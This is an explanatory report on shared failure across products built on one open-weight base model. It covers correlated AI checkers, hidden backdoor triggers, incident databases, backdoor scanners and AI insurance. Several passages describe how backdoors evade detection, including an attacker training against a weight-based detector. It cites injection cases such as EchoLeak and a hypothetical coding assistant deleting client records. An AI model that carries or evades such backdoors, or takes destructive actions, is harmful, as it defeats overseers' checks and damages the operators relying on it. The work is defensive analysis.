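A backup built on the same base model helps if a server breaks, but if a trigger in a request makes the first copy fail, the backup will probably fail on the same request. Retraining the backup with a different random seed adds little protection even against ordinary errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding a second judge trained this way raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

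Safety often relies on several layers of protection, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion attempts. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add no protection. Even if only one-tenth of each layer's failures come from a fault shared by all ten, as in the beta-factor model, they all fail together about one time in a hundred.

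Dung and Mai also looked for conditions in which seven methods of making AI systems safe would fail. The three that are easiest to add to current training would fail in almost all the same conditions. Their analysis is based on reasoning, not experiments, but it suggests that the methods that are easiest to add may also share the most failure conditions.

Suppose the insurer adds a second copy of its model to check proposed payments. Ghanem gives a formula for the errors that get past such a checker:

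errors that get through = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors on the same kinds of case where the product tends to make them. Suppose one claim in ten is unusual, and the product makes mistakes on 2% of ordinary claims and 32% of unusual ones, for an average error rate of 5%. The checker misses 5% of mistakes on ordinary claims and 55% on unusual ones, so its average miss rate is 10%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5% of claims wrongly paid, but the true figure is 1.85%. Ghanem suggests testing for this by comparing how often a checker misses the product's own mistakes with how often it misses independently planted mistakes. If the first rate is higher, the checker's failures are correlated with the product's.

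This problem also occurs in software written without AI. In a well-known experiment that Ghanem describes, Knight and Leveson had 27 people or teams independently write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A trigger can make the overlap much worse. If a fraudulent letter contains a trigger that makes the insurer's product approve a payment, a checker on the same base that reads the letter receives the trigger too. It might approve the payment or produce gibberish, depending on what the attacker planted. A checker that sees only the proposed payment and the customer's policy may never receive the trigger, and could still object. Limiting the checker's input this way wouldn't help if the trigger were a date that appeared in both prompts.

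Choosing a checker from another developer doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), errors from a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than errors from two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a judge with the arrangement whose errors least resembled the judge's improved the score by 10 points, while using the arrangement whose errors were most similar improved it by 3. The test covered only six arrangements. For ordinary errors, an operator should measure whether a checker makes different errors instead of assuming so because it has a different developer. Using a different base model matters more than these measurements when the concern is planted triggers.

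A fixed rule in ordinary software can't inherit a flaw in the base model's weights. The insurer could require a person to approve any payment above a certain amount, whatever the models recommend. The rule would let through thousands of small wrong payments, but it would limit the size of each one.

### The case for one well-examined base

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics exaggerate the dangers of a shared algorithm, partly because faults are easier to find when every outcome can be traced to one system. A correction can also reach everyone who uses that system, although with open weights each operator has to install it. Their hiring simulations included an ensemble, a single system that averages many independent estimates of each candidate. It chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both did better than one ordinary shared algorithm. They concede that building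 such an ensemble may cost too much. If many companies bought the same ensemble from one supplier, that supplier's software would become another common cause of failure.

They also expect competition to limit the harm, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm has missed. That incentive is weaker when the shared flaw is a hidden trigger. A company that builds on an unusual base model gains nothing from it unless its competitors fail, and in the meantime it pays for the extra work. A second model needs its own adapter, prompts and tests. Sending every request to both models would also roughly double the computing cost, unless one of them were much smaller.

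Whether one base is safer than many depends largely on how easily testers can find flaws. Suppose every new base has one dangerous flaw, and all the available testers working on a single base would find it 99% of the time. If they divided their time equally among ten bases, and each hour of testing had the same chance of success, they would miss the flaw in any given base 63% of the time. Of 10,000 products built on those ten bases, an average of about 6,300 would then have an undiscovered flaw, compared with 100 if they all used one base.

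Suppose the flaw is a carefully hidden backdoor that all the testers together would find only one time in ten. The average number of flawed products becomes about 9,900 with ten bases and 9,000 with one, so concentrating the testers on one base hardly helps. But with one base, there is a 90% chance that a single trigger can reach every product. With ten bases, nearly every product has a flaw, but a single trigger can reach at most a tenth of them unless the bases share poisoned data or descend from one another.

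Audits of secretly loyal Qwen models suggest that planted behaviour can be hard to find, since none of the methods tried from the outside worked until the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to. Concentrating on one base model also helps only if people keep testing it, and interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average.

A company can move only some of its work to a second base. The insurer could keep its popular model for ordinary letters and use a model with a different base to check large payments, where a missed trigger would cost the most. It would first have to ask both suppliers which base they started from, which may not be public.

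## Noticing, repairing and insuring a shared failure

Suppose the payroll firm's coding assistant deletes a folder of client records. An engineer restores it from a backup, reads the log, adds a rule against deleting anything in that folder and closes the ticket the same day. The repair is complete if the failure was isolated. But if a trigger for a flaw in the base model has started to circulate, as in the earlier example, 1,000 companies have similar tickets that week, and another 6,000 products have not yet received the trigger.

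### Nobody collects the odd incidents

An engineer who sees one product misbehave has little reason to look further, because language models occasionally do strange things. With open weights, nobody else sees the traffic of all the products. An outsider who spotted a pattern might not know whom to warn, since SentinelLABS could not determine what type of network hosted nearly a fifth of the public Ollama servers it found.

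A shared incident database could bring the tickets together. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes one at NIST, the US standards agency. It would be based on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The aviation system removes names from reports and gives people who file them some protection from enforcement, and pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year. Under the CSIS proposal, reporting would be voluntary for routine AI incidents and compulsory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

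Such a database would reveal a shared failure only if operators named the base model in their reports. Suppose they report one failure in 20. The 10,000 products would normally produce one report every two weeks, and a common-cause week would produce about 50. Anyone sorting reports by base model would see the jump. Without the base model's name, those 50 would be mixed in with reports about all other AI products. If the database received 5,000 reports a week, the total would vary by about 70 from week to week by chance alone, so 50 extra reports would not stand out.

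CSIS argues that AI incident reports need less secrecy than software vulnerability reports, since an attacker learns nothing from hearing that a model invented a medical code. This holds for most ordinary errors but not for a hidden trigger, because a report that quotes the input would let anyone use the trigger against products still running the flawed weights. The database would have to publicly name the base model and the kind of failure while keeping the inputs private.

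Reports also have to arrive in time. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a failure triggered by a date could do all its damage within 24. The law also doesn't cover the payroll firm or the hospital, which only use the models.

### Tracing the failure to the base

Anyone who suspects a shared flaw can replay the failing input on the original base model, another derivative and an unrelated model. If the base and the derivative fail and the unrelated model doesn't, the base is the likely source. The test needs the exact input, including the system prompt and any date the chat template added, and many operators won't have kept it. A hospital, for example, may have kept the input but be unable to share it because it contains a patient's letter.

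The other companies then have to find out whether the warning applies to them. Matsuoka recommends recording the exact version of a product's base model, adapters, tokenizer, prompt templates, tools and approved memory. Operators can do this with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. If two operators' weight files have the same hash, they have the same weights.

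A hash is a poor way to tell whether two models are related, though. Quantizing a model changes its hash completely even when the flaw survives, so the record also has to name the parent model and the parent's parent. A hash also does not show that a file is safe. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a malicious file can have an accurate checksum. A lineage record is only as reliable as the suppliers who fill it in, which was the problem when Cursor did not disclose its base model.

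The cause may also lie outside the model's weights. Matsuoka describes dormant instructions that an attacker leaves in an agent's long-term memory, a plugin or a startup file, where they can produce the same behaviour as a backdoor. An operator who replaces the model but leaves those instructions in place would still have the problem.

### Blocking, retraining and replacing

An operator who knows that the base model is at fault can try three things. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company with competent engineers.

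| Repair | What the operator needs | Likely time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the trigger | The trigger itself, and a filter in front of the model | Hours | Variants of the trigger get through |
| Retrain the model | Training data, computing power, and a test that brings out the flaw | Days to weeks | The flaw survives or returns in another form |
| Change the base | A model with a different ancestry, plus new adapters, prompts and tests | Weeks | The new base has a flaw of its own |

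Blocking the trigger is quickest, and for a date trigger, removing the date from the prompt may be enough. Phrases are harder to block because, as Microsoft found, part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a 2026 study, tested trigger words distinct from the planted ones. These also drew harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A filter for one exact string would therefore leave much of the backdoor usable.

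Retraining is the least certain of the three. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years paying teams to find and remove planted behaviour. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls complete removal unsolved because the methods reduce the threat but a defender can't be certain that the model is clean. Matsuoka cites more encouraging work in which a specialised kind of training weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models its developers tested. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the main option when Microsoft's scanner flags a model is to discard it.

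That leaves changing the base, which many operators will put off. The payroll firm has engineers, but a shop that bought its chat assistant from a contractor who has since closed may not know that it runs a language model on its own server, let alone which one. If a tenth of the remaining operators made the change each week, about 3,500 of the 10,000 products would still have the flaw after ten weeks and about 650 after six months. In practice, repair would probably slow down further, because the most attentive operators would act first.

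### New versions and old copies

The publisher of an open model can release corrected weights but can't recall the copies already in use. Deleting the old file from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page, but it also removes the page where an operator might have read a warning and makes the faulty file harder for researchers to examine. DeepSeek left V3.1 up after fixing it but didn't add a warning.

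A hosted provider can fix a shared flaw for all its customers at once. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, inside its own service and said it knew of no customers who had been attacked through it. If 10,000 companies had each run their own copy of the assistant, each would have had to install the fix.

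A channel that delivers a repair to everybody can also deliver a fault. A destructive instruction got into Amazon's Q coding assistant through a build credential with too many permissions, and Amazon sent out the clean version through the same channel that had delivered the faulty one. A hosted service is still clearly better placed to repair a flaw already in the weights, provided its owner notices the flaw.

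### Searching the published file

Open weights have one advantage here, which is that anyone may examine the file and a finding applies to every unmodified copy. If a researcher found a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the finding would apply to thousands of products, including those whose operators have never tested anything, but each operator would still have to hear about it.

Microsoft's scanner is the best-known attempt to do this at scale. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to produce such fragments, picks out suspicious strings and checks whether they disturb the model the way triggers do. Matsuoka reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about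 20%, which would matter to anyone scanning thousands of models. The scanner did less well on backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies.

A backdoor triggered by a topic may not leak in this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 samples the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it.

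Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test what an auditor can do with only the weights and an idea of what behaviour to worry about. Three methods that search for a trigger step by step found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A cruder method, which tried about 24,000 candidate strings on some 150 prompts each, picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the team had included the planted trigger among the candidates. A real auditor could test every single token in a vocabulary by generating several million answers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many to test this way. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably brings out every backdoor. They also found that some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general,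 a sign of tampering that takes less computation to check.

#### Reading the weights without running the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and an auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights to isolate the changes. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines adapters, which consist only of these changes. Its detector separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy on three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The detector has to learn from labelled examples of both kinds, and similar methods seem to become less accurate on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a test in which the score for telling the two kinds apart fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing.

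Khilar's own method tries to identify the trigger. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, because any fine-tuning amplifies certain tokens. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two models with well under a billion parameters each.

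Khilar then found that an attacker who knew the statistic could add a penalty for it during training, which made the method fail every time while the backdoor still worked perfectly. Finding the trace also wasn't enough to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

All of this subtraction needs a trusted original. For the claims letters adapter or a quantized copy from a stranger, the developer's own release serves as the reference. Subtraction can't help if the flaw is in that release, which is the case that could affect all 10,000 products. Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a reference, and it labelled four of five backdoored files correctly. It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so an operator who rejected every suspicious model would have no clean model left to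 use.

Khilar summarises proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find, at least in certain kinds of network simpler than today's language models. A base model's developer has this direct control over the weights, while someone who can only poison training data seems to be in a weaker position. Matsuoka found no public confirmation of a backdoor in any released model's weights, but existing detection tools could easily have missed a well-made one.

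The work may still help with accidental flaws. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from the training data that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers. They also report that some detection methods find these as well.

### Precautions that don't depend on finding the flaw

An operator can wait before adopting a new base model. One that waited five weeks to adopt DeepSeek V3.1 would have gone straight to the corrected version. Waiting works only because other operators adopt the model sooner and find its faults, and it is useless against a trigger set for a date two years away. An operator can also move 5% of its requests to the new model first and compare the results. This catches faults that appear in ordinary use, and switching back is easy because the old model is still running.

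Limits on permissions help more, because they lower the harm rate whatever the trigger is, even if no one ever finds it. In the running example, 2,000 products encounter the trigger and still have the flaw, and half of those can do damage. If tighter limits meant that only one in 20 could, there would be 100 failures that week instead of 1,000. As the variance example showed, reducing the share of products that fail narrows the spread of losses more than reducing the frequency of common causes by the same factor.

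Matsuoka's version of this is a broker, an ordinary program that stands between the model and its tools and applies fixed rules. If the model tries to delete 40,000 files, for example, the broker blocks the request and records it in a log that the model can't alter. A blocked request for mass deletion is much easier to recognise as strange than an ambiguous answer, so the broker also improves the chance of noticing a failure. It would have kept the payroll firm's client records safe, and the firm would have learned on Tuesday that its assistant had tried to delete them.

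This protection makes agents less useful. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from steering an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests while keeping its security guarantee. A broker also can't stop harmful text, such as a wrong dose in a letter to a patient.

### Why insurers struggle with shared failures

An insurer can promise to cover many customers' disasters because few of them have one in a normal year. Suppose a single insurer covers all 10,000 companies and pays $100,000 per failure. With an average of 10 failures a week, it would pay an average of about $52 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, $57 million would be enough in 99 years out of 100. If they all come from common causes that each make 1,000 products fail at once, the insurer would need about $300 million to be equally safe.

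So the underwriter needs a cushion of about $5 million above its expected claims if failures are independent, and about $250 million if they are shared. Doubling the number of customers on the same base model raises the first figure to about $7.5 million and the second to about $500 million. Growth normally makes insurance safer relative to its size, but not when failures are shared.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. His concern was "1,000 or 10,000 losses—a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", as CSIS quotes the interview. A shared failure can be harder to cover even if the total loss is no larger, because nobody knows in advance how many policies it will affect.

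The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which helps insurers pass on part of their own risk, makes a similar point in a white paper summarised in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Hurricanes strike particular places in particular seasons, so an underwriter can limit how many houses it covers on one coast. A flaw in a widely used model can cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time. An underwriter could in theory limit how many customers it covers on one base, but it would have to know which base each customer uses. CSIS treats insurers' ignorance of their customers' AI as the most basic reason why AI is hard to insure.

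#### What policies cover in 2026

Many existing business policies don't mention AI, so whether they pay is often unclear until someone claims. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises customers warranties the company never offered. Because nobody has broken into a system, a cyber policy may not pay, and the liability policy may not either. The ambiguity is real, though Lockton Re wrote its report with Armilla, which sells AI insurance and benefits from such worries.

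Insurers have mostly responded by excluding AI from their policies. According to CSIS, standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies took effect in the United States on 1 January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. AIG filed for an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to apply it. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, usually up to $25 million or $50 million per customer.

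Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but not events that could cause widespread losses at the same time. This exclusion is narrower but matters more for shared failures. Under such terms, an insurer might pay the payroll firm for its deleted records if the failure was isolated but refuse if 1,000 other companies had lost theirs too. That gives the firm a reason not to help trace the failure to the shared weights. A reporting scheme that protects companies from regulators but not from insurers would probably miss some of the most important incidents.

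#### A public backstop

Private insurers also refused to cover nuclear power stations on their own. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator now buys private cover, all operators contribute to a second layer after a large accident, and the government stands behind both. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare something similar for catastrophic AI losses. Its illustrative figures, taken from a July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers, are roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. At those levels, a loss the size of the CrowdStrike outage, $5.4 billion, would exhaust the private cover, and the industry fund could easily cover the rest.

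CSIS concedes that the nuclear comparison is loose, since there are about a hundred reactors in known places and AI models run in millions of business processes. The comparison is weaker still for open-weight models, because the industry layer depends on having companies to bill. The publisher of a free model may earn nothing from it, may be in another country and doesn't know who its users are. Billing the users instead would require a list of operators, which nobody has.

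The law would also have to define which events count. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. An AI law that covered "a failure of a foundation model" would invite a similar dispute, with each side hiring experts to rerun inputs on old model weights.

Not everyone thinks a backstop is necessary. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. But even an unused backstop can weaken the incentive to avoid the risk, since a company that expects the government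 to cover its worst losses has less reason to pay for a second base model.

CSIS wants the incident database first, and also wants the government to license independent bodies to check how companies use AI. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the licensing idea, sponsored the research. Connecticut plans to license up to five such bodies in a trial starting in July 2027. If they recorded each customer's base model, an insurer could finally count how many of its policies depended on the same weights, and charge more for new policies as that number grew.
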